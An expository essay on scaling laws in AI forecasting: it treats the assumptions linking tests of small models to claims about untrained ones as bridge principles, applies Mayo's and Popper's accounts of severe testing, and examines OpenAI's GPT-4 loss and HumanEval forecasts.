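# Scaling laws as the link between tested AI models and models not yet trained

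## What is being assumed when tests of today's models support claims about a model not yet trained?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers have found that models' predictions improve in a regular way as the amount of computation grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this pattern that gives a model's prediction error, or some other measure, as a function of computation, model size or data.

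Scaling laws have become important because large models are very expensive to train, and people want to know something about them beforehand. A test result describes only the model tested, so drawing a conclusion from it about a larger model not yet trained requires a further assumption connecting the two.

Take a simple case with invented figures. A developer trains three small models by the same method and gives each of them the same set of programming problems. They solve 10, 22 and 32 per cent. The developer fits a curve and concludes that a model with 1,000 times the computation of the largest of the three will solve about 51 per cent. Written out in full, the reasoning runs:

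1. The three small models had these prediction errors and these scores.
2. For models built in this way, the curve that relates computation to prediction error still holds at 1,000 times the computation of the largest model tested.
3. For models built in this way, the relation between prediction error and score still holds at the lower error that the curve gives for the larger model.
4. The developer will build the larger model in this way.

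Therefore the larger model will solve about 51 per cent of the problems.

The larger model is called the target model. The extrapolation factor, here 1,000, is the target model's computation divided by that of the largest run in the fit. Premise 1 reports measurements, and the other three premises go beyond them.

### Loss, training compute and the curve between them

The technical name for a model's prediction error is loss. It is measured on text the model was not trained on. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one in eight gives about 2.1, and one in thirty-three gives about 3.5. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

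Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, estimated it with the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

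OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scaling law in its basic form:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

In the equation L = aCᵇ + c, L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain no matter how large the model became, because many sentences can continue in more than one sensible way. The remaining term, aCᵇ, is the reducible loss. It shrinks as compute grows because the exponent b is negative, and a is its value when C equals 1.

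In the invented case, let C be compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, and let a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1.5. The smallest model has C = 1 and a loss of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.79, so a thousandfold increase halves it. The target model has C = 100,000. Its reducible loss is 2 × 100,000⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.63, so its total loss is 2.13.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Problems solved |
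|---|---|---|---|
| Small model 1 | 10²⁰ | 3.50 | 10% |
| Small model 2 | 10²¹ | 3.09 | 22% |
| Small model 3 | 10²² | 2.76 | 32% |
| Target model | 10²⁵ | 2.13 (predicted) | 51% (predicted) |

The scores come from a second relation, between loss and task performance (a model's score on a task). Among the small models, the score rises by about 30 points for each unit the loss falls. The forecast of 51 per cent comes from extending that trend to a loss of 2.13.

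### Why the conclusion needs every premise

Suppose that premise 2 is false, and that loss follows the curve up to 10²³ FLOP but then stays at 2.50 however much compute the developer adds. The measurements on the small models would all be the same, but the target model would solve about 40 per cent of the problems. Carl Hempel's *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of science, makes the general point with sodium salts. Even if every sample so far has turned a Bunsen flame yellow, a new kind of salt may not. A kind that has passed the test may also fail under conditions nobody has tried, such as a very strong magnetic field. In the same way, the loss curve may fail under a thousandfold increase in compute, which nobody has tried.

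Without premise 3, the developer has a predicted loss but no predicted score. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that scaling laws for loss are well established, while the literature on particular capabilities is much less conclusive. OpenAI mentions several tasks on which models had become worse with scale, and reports that GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of them, Hindsight Neglect. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have forecast a further decline on that task.

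Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it concerns the developer's conduct rather than the shape of a curve. OpenAI includes this condition both when it says the scaling law describes the loss of "properly-trained" models and when it fits the law to small models that shared GPT-4's methodology. The formula C ≈ 6ND shows why the condition is necessary. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes the same compute as training one with 10 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, so a law with C as its only variable predicts the same loss for both. Such a law can be reliable only if the developer always uses the same rule to divide compute between the size of the model and the amount of text.

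Unlike the other two premises, premise 4 is one that the developer can help make true. OpenAI says it developed infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably across scales because extensive tuning of a very large model is not feasible. But developers also want to improve their methods between one model and the next. Effective compute, which adjusts the compute figure for better algorithms, is an attempt to preserve the inference when they do.

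Premise 1 can also fail if the test questions were in the training text, because a high score may then reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training set, and left that benchmark out of its reported results.

With all four premises in place, the argument is deductively valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. The forecast is still uncertain because the premises are, but each premise can be examined separately. A correct forecast would not show that every premise was true. The target model might reach a loss of 2.30 instead of the predicted 2.13, and its score might also climb more steeply than the small models suggested. These two errors could cancel and leave the score at 51 per cent. How strongly a successful forecast supports a claim depends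 on whether the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed if it were false.

### Auxiliary hypotheses and bridge principles

Philosophers of science have a name for assumptions that do this sort of work. An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that one must add to a hypothesis before it yields a testable prediction, or to a test result before it supports a wider claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the idea to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that a single hypothesis has no observable consequences by itself. It acquires them only in company with other beliefs, for instance about how the measuring instruments work. (Duhem's better-known problem, where to put the blame when a prediction fails, follows directly from this.)

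*Testing hypotheses (cont.)*, a set of course notes on Hempel, states that if H (the hypothesis under test) and A (the auxiliary hypothesis) are true, then I (the predicted observation) is true. The example comes from the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s, where the physician Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that doctors were carrying infectious matter from the autopsy room to women in labour (H). He predicted that deaths from childbed fever would fall if the staff washed their hands in chlorinated lime (I). This prediction assumed that chlorinated lime destroys the infectious matter (A). Hempel reports that 11.4 per cent of the mothers in Semmelweis's division died of the fever in 1846 and 1.27 per cent in 1848, after the washing began. Had the lime been useless, the deaths would have continued even though Semmelweis was right about their cause.

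Just as Semmelweis needed his auxiliary hypothesis to get from a hypothesis to a prediction, the developer with three small models needs premises 2, 3 and 4 to get from test results to a claim about another model. A bridge principle is an auxiliary hypothesis used to apply a result from tested models to the target model. Some auxiliary hypotheses in the argument are not bridge principles. For example, the assumption that the test questions were absent from the training text is only about the tested models.

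The term has an older meaning in philosophy. *On Hempel on Hempel* (Lutz 2024) describes Hempel's 1970 account, in which a theory consists of internal principles and bridge principles. The internal principles describe the theory's own entities in theoretical terms. The bridge principles connect these terms with vocabulary that scientists understood before the theory was introduced. *Theories in Science*, another set of course notes, gives the example of a principle that relates electrons to voltage and current. The older vocabulary need not refer to things anyone can directly observe, and may come from an earlier theory. For example, physicists already used wavelengths to describe the light that Niels Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom had to explain.

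The bridge principles in the scaling argument connect one group of models to another, rather than one vocabulary to another as Hempel's do. Premise 3 is closest to Hempel's sense because it also connects loss, a technical quantity, to something people outside the field care about.

Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988) offers a closer parallel for premise 4. It considers the prediction that two bar magnets, hanging side by side on threads, will swing into a straight line. The prediction fails if there is a strong air current or another magnet nearby, and the theory of magnetism cannot rule these out. Hempel used the word "proviso" for the unstated assumption that no such factor is at work. He noted that a proviso belongs to a particular application of a theory and not to the theory as a whole. Someone therefore has to check it afresh each time, which for scaling laws means each time a developer plans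 a new model. Hempel also noted that the theory contains no probabilities for the disturbances, such as how often air currents occur. Similarly, the margin of error around a fitted loss curve reflects scatter among the small runs. It does not include the chance that the developer will change the training data or that the large run will go wrong.

Some philosophers would object to writing these assumptions as premises. Corey Dethier argues that auxiliary hypotheses are usually tools rather than steps in an argument, and that we should judge them by whether they are reliable for the task, not whether they are true. Engineers seem to treat scaling laws this way. Few of them need L(C) = aCᵇ + c to be exactly true, since a curve that is accurate to within a few hundredths is enough for planning a run. The numbered premises can meet this objection if "holds" is taken to mean "holds closely enough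 for this purpose". A curve that is good enough for one user may then not be good enough for another.

### Untrained, untested and altered models

Claims that go beyond test results come in three kinds, and they do not all need the same premises.

Claims about a model not yet trained are the most demanding. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field for anticipating AI performance and safety, uses "hypotheticality" to mean a predictor's capacity to extrapolate to systems that do not exist. One of its examples is a company that wants to forecast the task performance of "a class of hypothetical LLMs" from their compute, parameters and training tokens. The company needs premises 2, 3 and 4 together, and it cannot check any of them on the target model when it makes the forecast.

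Other claims concern a model that a developer has trained but not tested. The developer can measure the loss, so premise 2 is no longer needed, and premise 4 can be checked by looking in the records of the training run to see whether the developer kept to the method. Premise 3 must still be assumed, because a measured loss of 2.13 might not correspond to a score of 51 per cent. Testing would settle this, so such claims are most useful while the tests are still under way, or where a test would be slow or dangerous.

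The third kind concerns a model tested only in an earlier version. A developer may test a model at the end of text prediction and then continue with post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). This may involve little or no extrapolation in compute. The bridge principle is instead that the later changes did not affect the property tested, and whether it holds depends on the property. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions and found that the two versions did equally well on average, so the earlier version's exam results would have been a good guide to the later version's. But OpenAI reports that post-training improved results on measures of factuality and adherence to desired behaviour, so the earlier version's results on those measures would have been out of date.

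### Who relies on these claims

Developers rely on scaling laws first of all for planning, because a very large training run is a single expensive attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues describe how predictable scaling lets engineers choose between designs and reduce the risk of the investment by predicting the benefit of extra compute. A forecast of loss is enough for much of this planning. If one design has a lower predicted loss than another at the same compute, the engineer has a reason to prefer it without knowing which tasks the model will be able to do.

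Safety decisions require predictions of a model's capabilities as well as its loss. One reason OpenAI gives for forecasting is that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment". A safety policy must also specify when to test. It may require new tests whenever compute has grown by a certain factor since the last round, which leaves the models in between untested. Such a rule relies on the claim that none of those models has gained a dangerous capability that the last round did not find. Loss alone does not support that claim. Schaeffer and colleagues note that loss is hard to translate into quantities such as harm to society or effects on jobs, which is why economists and governments are also interested in capabilities.

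Forecasting errors also have different consequences for the two groups. A developer whose forecast is too optimistic spends a lot of money on a disappointing model. A safety team that underestimates the target model may not test for a dangerous capability until the model is in use. A curve that is reliable enough for the developer may well be too imprecise for the safety team, particularly when the team needs to know about one specific capability and the evidence is a smooth trend in average loss.

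## What would count as a severe test of a scaling law?

A forecast of loss can come true even though the scaling law behind it is wrong. The developer may have made the forecast so vague that almost any result would have fitted it, or may have made a dozen forecasts and published only the one that worked. The law may also hold up to the scale of the new model and fail slightly beyond it. How strongly a successful forecast supports the law depends on how likely that success would have been if the law were false.

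Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, built a general account of evidence on this idea in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). Her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) starts from the minimum requirement that a method provides no evidence for a claim if it was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim and had little or no capacity to find the claim's flaws. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". Under her stronger requirement, a result is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none.

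Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, say that a claim passes a severe test if it meets two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have had a very high probability of producing worse agreement if the claim were false. Their informal example is a student who gets a high mark in a difficult exam. The mark is good evidence that she has mastered the material if a student who had not would hardly ever do so well. Mayo and Spanos think this inference is better justified by what the mark indicates about this student than by how rarely such inferences would go wrong over many students. This reasoning suits scaling laws because a developer usually trains a very large model only once, so there is no long run of repetitions to appeal to.

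### The same success against different rivals

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer fits a scaling law to small runs and forecasts a loss of 1.200 for a larger model. Training the larger model again from a different random starting point would give a slightly different loss, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs. The developer announces beforehand that a measured loss within 0.010 of the forecast will count as agreement. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the law holds, the measured loss will fall between 1.190 and 1.210 about 95 per cent of the time.

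The law could be false in many ways. If the curve flattens early, the larger model's expected loss might be 1.240. The top of the agreed range, 1.210, is six standard deviations below that, so the chance of agreement is about one in a billion. If the curve flattens only shortly before it reaches the larger model, the expected loss might be 1.205. The top of the range is then one standard deviation above the expected loss, so the forecast would succeed about 84 per cent of the time.

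| What is true of the curve | Expected loss | Chance that the forecast succeeds | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law holds | 1.200 | 95% | 5% |
| It flattens early | 1.240 | About 1 in a billion | Almost 100% |
| It flattens late | 1.205 | 84% | 16% |
| It bends only beyond the larger model | 1.200 | 95% | 5% |

If the forecast succeeds, the developer has very good evidence that the curve did not flatten early, but poor evidence that it did not flatten late, since the forecast would usually have succeeded even if it had. The severity of the test therefore depends on the claim. Mayo and Spanos treat severity as a function of the test, the outcome and the claim inferred from them.

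They illustrate this with a character called Ms Rosy. A researcher takes 100 measurements of a quantity, such as the concentration of lead in blood, to find out whether its mean is above 12. The standard deviation of the sample mean is 0.2, and the researcher will report an excess only if the sample mean is above 12.4. The sample mean is 12.3, and Ms Rosy concludes that the true mean exceeds 12 by no more than 0.1. But if the true mean were 12.1, the sample mean would be 12.3 or lower 84 per cent of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The claim that the true mean is no higher than 13 passes on the same data with a severity of 0.9997. Her 0.16 matches the 16 per cent in the table because in both cases the limit is one standard deviation above the value being considered.

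The developer can use the measured loss, and not just its agreement with the forecast, to judge how large an excess over the forecast the test rules out. Suppose the measured loss is 1.207. If the expected loss were 1.205, a result higher than 1.207 would occur only about 34 per cent of the time, so the result gives little support to the claim that the expected loss is 1.205 or less. If the expected loss were 1.220, a higher result would occur more than 99 per cent of the time. The claim that the expected loss is no more than about 1.215 has a severity of 95 per cent. The developer can therefore report that, at this scale, the expected loss exceeds the forecast by no more than 0.015, and leave users to decide whether an excess of that size would matter.

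A narrower tolerance would do little to reveal a late flattening. If the developer counted only results within 0.002 as agreement, the forecast would succeed 19 per cent of the time under late flattening, but only 31 per cent of the time if the law were true. Repeating the run would help, because the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.00125, which makes a gap of 0.005 easy to see, but no developer is likely to train its largest model 16 times. The practical alternative is to test at higher compute, where the gap between the law and the flattened curve is larger. If the gap grew to 0.030 after another tenfold increase in compute, and the run-to-run variation stayed the same, a forecast with the original tolerance would succeed by luck about three times in 100,000.

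### Breaks beyond the largest run

In the last row of the table, the curve bends only beyond the models tested, like the curve in the three-model example that levelled off at 2.50. The forecast therefore succeeds exactly as often as it would if the law were true, and tightening the tolerance, repeating the run or testing other models of the same size doesn't change that.

Many successes on smaller models do not remove the difficulty either. Mayo describes weighing herself on three sets of scales before and after a stay in Britain. On her return, all three show a gain of at least four pounds, though they still register correctly when she picks up three copies of a one-pound book. She argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if the scales were accurate for objects of known weight and misleading only for her. The conclusion of such an argument can be more reliable than any single reading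 behind it. But someone extrapolating a scaling law cannot so easily dismiss the possibility that the law holds for the models whose loss is known and fails for the target model, because the target is larger and greater size might be what makes the law fail.

A successful forecast can therefore be severe evidence for a bounded claim, for instance that loss follows the curve to within 0.015 up to 10²⁵ FLOP. The claim that it will do so at 10²⁶ FLOP has not passed the same test. Including the new run in the fit reduces the extrapolation factor tenfold, but the developer still needs a bridge principle like premise 2 of the original argument to extend the claim to 10²⁶ FLOP.

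### Popper's severity, and why selection matters to Mayo

The demand for severe tests comes from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. Popper also offered a measure. As Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, sets it out, the severity of a test is

p(e, hb) / p(e, b)

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge that nobody is questioning during the test. The top line is the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and the background, and the bottom line is its probability given the background alone. In the worked example, e is a loss between 1.190 and 1.210, and its probability given the law is about 0.95. If background knowledge said only that the loss would lie somewhere between 1.1 and 1.5, with every value equally likely, the probability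 of e without the law would be 0.05 and the ratio about 19. If people in the field already expected a loss close to 1.200 for other reasons, and gave e a probability of 0.8, the ratio would drop to about 1.2.

Popper also required tests to be sincere, by which he meant a rule of method, not a state of mind. Rubin explains that the evidence should be improbable given background knowledge, with a probability well below one half, and that the test should set the hypothesis against a significant accepted theory that predicts something else. A developer can follow both rules by making a forecast that differs from what engineers would have guessed anyway and from what a respectable competing formula gives. Such a forecast is a better test on both Popper's account and Mayo's.

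They differ on whether it matters how the developer arrived at the forecast. Popper's ratio depends only on three statements, regardless of where they came from. Suppose the developer privately fits four formulas to the small runs, which give forecasts of 1.180, 1.200, 1.220 and 1.240. With a tolerance of 0.010, the four ranges together cover everything from 1.170 to 1.250. The measured loss is 1.198, and the developer publishes the formula that gave 1.200. Popper's ratio for that formula is still 19. But any result between 1.170 and 1.250 would have matched at least one formula, even if none of the four described how loss behaves in large models. The result does count against the three formulas that missed, but it is almost worthless as a test of whether the developer's way of choosing formulas can be relied on for the next model.

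Mayo calls this a biasing selection effect, in which someone selects the data, the hypothesis or the criterion for passing in a way that lowers severity or makes it impossible to assess. She compares it to a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target round the tightest cluster of holes. Her example from medicine is closer to curve fitting. At Duke University in 2007–10, more than 100 patients signed up for trials in which a statistical model was to choose their chemotherapy. A student reported that when the model's developers checked it, they removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. When Baggerly and Coombes, researchers at another cancer centre, kept the training data separate from the test data, the model's predictions were no better than chance. A developer who leaves out small training runs because they lie off the curve, and calls them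 badly tuned, risks the same mistake.

Selection can also occur between forecasts. Suppose ten teams each make one independent forecast, and each has a 30 per cent chance of success even if its law is false. If all ten laws are false, the chance that at least one forecast succeeds is still 97 per cent. If only successful teams publish, a reader who sees a single good forecast and puts the chance of a fluke at 30 per cent underestimates it.

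According to Rubin, Popper replies that a scientist's private bias does no great harm, because colleagues will be eager to refute a pet theory. That is a reasonable expectation when many laboratories can repeat the experiment, but few organisations can afford to repeat a very large training run. Popper's view of what passing a test achieves is a more serious problem for people who use scaling laws to plan new models, because they need an inductive inference, one that goes beyond the data. Mayo and Spanos point out that for Popper, high corroboration is at most a report of how a hypothesis has performed so far, and does not entitle anyone to rely on it. Mayo accepts that passing a severe test gives grounds for an inductive inference, and takes on the burden of showing that the test was reliable.

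### A checklist for forecasts

These considerations suggest what to look for when a developer reports that a scaling law forecast a model's loss correctly:

1. The developer fixed the forecast in advance, along with the formula, the runs used in the fit and the method of fitting.
2. The developer stated how close the result had to be, and how much loss varies between repeated runs.
3. The extrapolation factor was large enough for plausible alternatives to give clearly different losses.
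4. The developer named those alternatives and gave the loss expected on each.
5. The developer reported every forecast, including those that failed and those for runs it abandoned.

A forecast that meets the first item is called a registered forecast, because it was recorded before the outcome could be known. Meeting one item does not make up for missing another. For example, if the tolerance were 0.050 instead of 0.010, the forecast of 1.200 would succeed 98 per cent of the time even if the curve had flattened early. A larger extrapolation factor or a more carefully recorded prediction would not fix this.

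Percentages can also make a tolerance look stricter than it is. An error of 0.010 is less than 1 per cent of a loss of 1.200. But if the irreducible loss is 1.000, only the remaining 0.200 depends on scale, and the same error is 5 per cent of that. It is better to compare the error with the gap between the forecast and its nearest serious alternative, which is why the fourth item affects the verdict most. The alternative can be as simple as a straight line through the last few small runs, which is enough to show whether the fitted formula added anything.

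### Objections from Bayesians and others

Bayesian statisticians measure support for a hypothesis by its probability, which they update as evidence comes in. They object that severity ignores how plausible the alternatives were before the test. Suppose someone gives the law a prior probability of 50 per cent, late flattening 30 per cent and early flattening 20 per cent. After the forecast succeeds, Bayes's theorem puts the law at about 65 per cent, late flattening at about 35 per cent and early flattening at almost zero. Someone else who had good theoretical reasons to think late flattening very unlikely would end up nearly certain of the law. Yet the severity of the test against late flattening is 16 per cent for both people.

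Mayo regards this as a virtue, because a claim can be probable yet badly tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, well before they regarded its existence as well tested in about 2012. In the Duke case, the researchers' strong belief in their model did not make up for poor testing. Her reply seems right for published forecasts, whose readers want to know what the test added. It does not follow that a developer should ignore prior plausibility when deciding whether to spend money on a run. But if a break seems implausible mainly because similar curves have not broken yet, the prior repeats the evidence from smaller models and does not provide an independent check on the target.

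Bayesians and supporters of severe testing disagree less about the calculations than about what they mean. In *Error and Inference*, a review of the book of that name edited by Mayo and Spanos, Robert (2011) asks why a Bayes factor could not do the same job as severity. A Bayes factor divides the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. In the worked example, it is nearly a billion for the law against early flattening and only about 1.1 for the law against late flattening, the same pattern as severity. Brian Haig, a psychologist sympathetic to Mayo, gives her side's answer in his contribution to Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many Perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*. He argues that Bayesian methods cannot provide stringent tests unless supplemented with error probabilities, the rates at which a procedure reaches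 wrong conclusions. Those rates change when a developer fits four formulas and publishes one, but the Bayes factor for the published formula against a fixed alternative does not. Haig also notes that Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian, tries to falsify his models after fitting them, so the two camps are closer in practice than the theory suggests.

A harder objection concerns the words "if the claim were false". *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that the significance level of a statistical test is calculated by assuming the hypothesis is true, and that Mayo's 1996 book takes a long time to explain how to calculate a probability assuming it is false. Mayo criticises Bayesians for needing a probability for the "catchall", the set of all rival hypotheses, including those nobody has thought of. Robert answers that she needs one too, because "the law breaks" is not a definite hypothesis and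 does not assign a probability to any particular loss.

Mayo and Spanos deal with this by considering specific denials of a claim, as the worked example does with its values of 1.240 and 1.205. For scaling laws, a developer can go further and simulate the denials by generating artificial losses from a curve known to flatten, applying the usual fitting method to the small runs, and counting how often the forecast for the large run still succeeds. Mayo describes an early case of this approach. A Dr Playfair had found a formula connecting the specific gravities of elements with their atomic weights, though he had to adjust it afterwards in half the cases. The philosopher C. S. Peirce paired the specific gravities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that any match could only be accidental, and found about as many matches as Playfair had. Simulation gives pass rates only for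 the kinds of break that someone has thought to describe, so Robert's objection still stands against any claim of severity that does not specify the alternatives.

Robert also observes that when the alternative can be arbitrarily close to the hypothesis, no test can both usually accept the hypothesis when it is true and usually reject it when it is very slightly false. The late flattening in the worked example illustrates this, and a flattening that raised the loss by only 0.001 would be even harder to detect. This is a good reason to report how large a departure from the law the test could have found, instead of trying to settle whether the law is exactly true. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, doubt that this is enough. They argue that the standard methods on which Mayo builds can show that data are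 incompatible with a hypothesis but not that data support it. Their alternative gives each hypothesis two numbers, one for how possible it remains and another for how much support it has. This distinction is useful here because a loss of 1.207 leaves both the law and a late flattening possible but gives neither much support over the other.

All these probabilities depend on assumptions about the variation between runs. If the standard deviation were 0.015 instead of 0.005, the chance of success under early flattening would rise from one in a billion to about one in 45, and the forecast would fail half the time even if the law were true. The normal distribution may also be wrong, because a training run that goes badly can raise the loss by far more than ordinary scatter would. Robert objects that methods of this kind depend on the belief that one statistical model can be exactly true. Mayo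 answers that researchers can and should test their assumptions too, as part of what she calls an audit. This is easy with small models, but a developer that has trained its largest model only once has no direct measurement of how much the loss would vary, and has to estimate it from smaller runs. That step is also a bridge principle, and the one-in-a-billion figure is no more reliable than that step.

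A more technical criticism concerns the level of severity needed to accept a claim. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that if this level stays fixed, at 95 per cent for example, the procedure does not converge as data accumulate, and that the level has to rise with the sample size. This could matter for a developer with thousands of small runs, but it matters much less for the single large run that tests the extrapolation.

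### Does registering a forecast make the test more severe?

Preregistration means depositing a time-stamped plan of a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses before carrying it out. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has defended it in Mayo's terms, arguing that it lets others judge how severe a test was by comparing the plan with the report and looking for signs of selection. Rubin disputes this with two arguments.

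Rubin first argues that preregistration adds nothing on Popper's account, because Popper's measure of severity depends only on the content of the hypothesis, the evidence and the background knowledge, which readers can inspect no matter when they were written down. The argument is correct about Popper, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that the four private formulas matter.

The other argument accepts Mayo's account. Many supporters of preregistration allow researchers to depart from the plan when they see from the data that doing so would improve the study. Rubin argues that if such a procedure were repeated many times, it would include an unknown number of departures, which would raise its error rate by an unknown amount and leave its severity no clearer than without preregistration. Developers have many opportunities to depart from a plan during a training run. They may go back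 to an earlier point after the loss jumps, change the mixture of training text halfway through, or stop early, and then make a new forecast to fit the change. Even if each decision is sensible, outsiders cannot tell how often a false law would have passed unless they know which changes the developer would have made had the loss come out differently.

Mayo thinks that fixing a hypothesis in advance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. A researcher who does so can still interpret or report the results selectively, and data that people already had can be strong evidence, as the known irregularity in Mercury's orbit was for general relativity. By the same reasoning, a forecast worked out after a training run could test a scaling law as severely as a registered one if the measured loss had no influence on the choice of formula or data. But readers would have to take the developer's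 word that it had none. The time stamp on a registered forecast is evidence about how the developer carried out the test, though it does not itself make the test severe.

The strength of the evidence depends on how detailed the record is. Rubin cites a proposal by Lakens and colleagues that a plan should ideally include code to analyse the data and evaluate the result automatically. This is not difficult for a scaling law, because the developer can register the formula and its fitted constants along with the forecast of 1.200. If the run then uses 10 per cent less compute than planned, the code takes the actual compute and returns a slightly higher forecast, so nobody has to make a choice after seeing the loss. For changes the formula cannot handle, such as a new mixture of training text, the developer can publish the result alongside both the original forecast and any revised one.

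## How severe a test was the GPT-4 forecast?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report described two forecasts the company had made before the model finished training. One was of GPT-4's loss, and the other was of its performance on HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes Python functions. OpenAI said that both forecasts had succeeded, although they were based on models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The loss forecast was a severe test of some important claims. The HumanEval forecast tested less than it may appear to. OpenAI published too little about either forecast for outsiders to judge it fully.

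### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted L(C) = aCᵇ + c to the losses of its smaller models. It made its forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and says it used no partial results from the run. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training set as a sensible guard against memorisation. In a 2025 talk about a later model, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI speaker still considered the internal code the company's best test text because the company knows it is not publicly available.

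The GPT-4 forecast extrapolated by a factor of about 10,000 in compute, although OpenAI's description of the gap is ambiguous. It says that the smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. Read literally, this means that every model in the fit used at least one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and that the largest might have been almost as big as GPT-4. That reading must be wrong, because the compute axis on OpenAI's chart starts at one ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), whose researchers recovered the plotted points by image analysis, reports that they span about ten orders of magnitude. The same researchers take OpenAI to mean that no model in the fit used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, gives the gap as "10,000x less compute".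 The smaller models therefore covered roughly six orders of magnitude in compute, and the forecast extended four further.

How severe a test this was depends on what the loss would have been if the law were false. OpenAI did not publish the constants in its formula, but outsiders can estimate them. The researchers who recovered the points found an irreducible loss of about 0.92 bits per word and an exponent of about −0.12. (Bits come from using logarithms to base 2. One bit is about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used so far.) *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-4's loss on the chart as about 1.2 bits per word. If C is a fraction of GPT-4's compute, these figures give roughly

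L(C) ≈ 0.28 × C⁻⁰·¹² + 0.92

The loss on this curve is 1.77 at one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The table gives the loss GPT-4 would have had if the curve had continued in other ways.

| What is true of the curve | GPT-4's loss (bits per word) | Difference from the law |
|---|---|---|
| The law holds | 1.20 | 0 |
| It flattens at 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | 1.77 | +0.57 |
| It flattens at 1/100 | 1.41 | +0.21 |
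| It flattens at 1/10 | 1.29 | +0.09 |
| It flattens at 1/2 | 1.22 | +0.02 |
| It has no irreducible loss and keeps the slope of the larger small runs | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| It has no irreducible loss and an exponent of −0.05 from the largest small run onwards | 1.11 | −0.09 |

The last row uses the exponent that most published studies report when they leave out the irreducible loss, so a well-read outsider might have guessed it.

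GPT-4's point lies on the fitted curve in OpenAI's chart, where a difference of 0.2 bits would be easy to see. The forecast is therefore strong evidence that the curve did not flatten in the first hundredfold increase in compute beyond the small runs, and that the irreducible loss was needed. A difference of 0.09 bits is harder to judge by eye, because it is less than 2 per cent of the height of the chart, which runs from 1 to 6 bits. The recovered points provide slightly more evidence, because the fitted curve accounts for 99.99 per cent of the variation in their losses, which leaves little room for GPT-4 to be 0.09 bits away from it. However, that fit appears to include GPT-4's own point, which would have pulled the curve towards it. Nothing OpenAI published can rule out a flattening in the last doubling of compute.

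Forecasts of this kind do fail, sometimes over much smaller increases in compute. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an attempt to compare two training designs by extending power laws from small runs. One design departed from its curve before compute had grown tenfold, and the other before thirtyfold. The curves also overestimated the compute at which one design overtakes the other by more than a factor of ten. The paper calls these fits naive, and a more careful method might have done better. But it also notes that the techniques and conditions that allowed OpenAI to extrapolate so much further remain unclear.

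### The HumanEval forecast

A model's pass rate on a HumanEval problem is the share of its attempts that produce working code. OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed this power law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C⁻ᵏ

Here E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of a pass rate below 100 per cent is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side falls towards zero as the pass rates approach 100 per cent.

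A forecast of the mean log pass rate does not give the percentage that appears in tables of results, because the average of the logarithms can be very different from the logarithm of the average. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 50 per cent on one problem and 2 per cent on another. Its average pass rate is 26 per cent. The negative logarithms of the two rates are 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, 2.30, corresponds to a pass rate of only 10 per cent, because the logarithm gives the hard problem more weight. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 67.0 per cent on HumanEval, against 48.1 per cent for GPT-3.5, but the forecast it describes was of the mean log pass rate.

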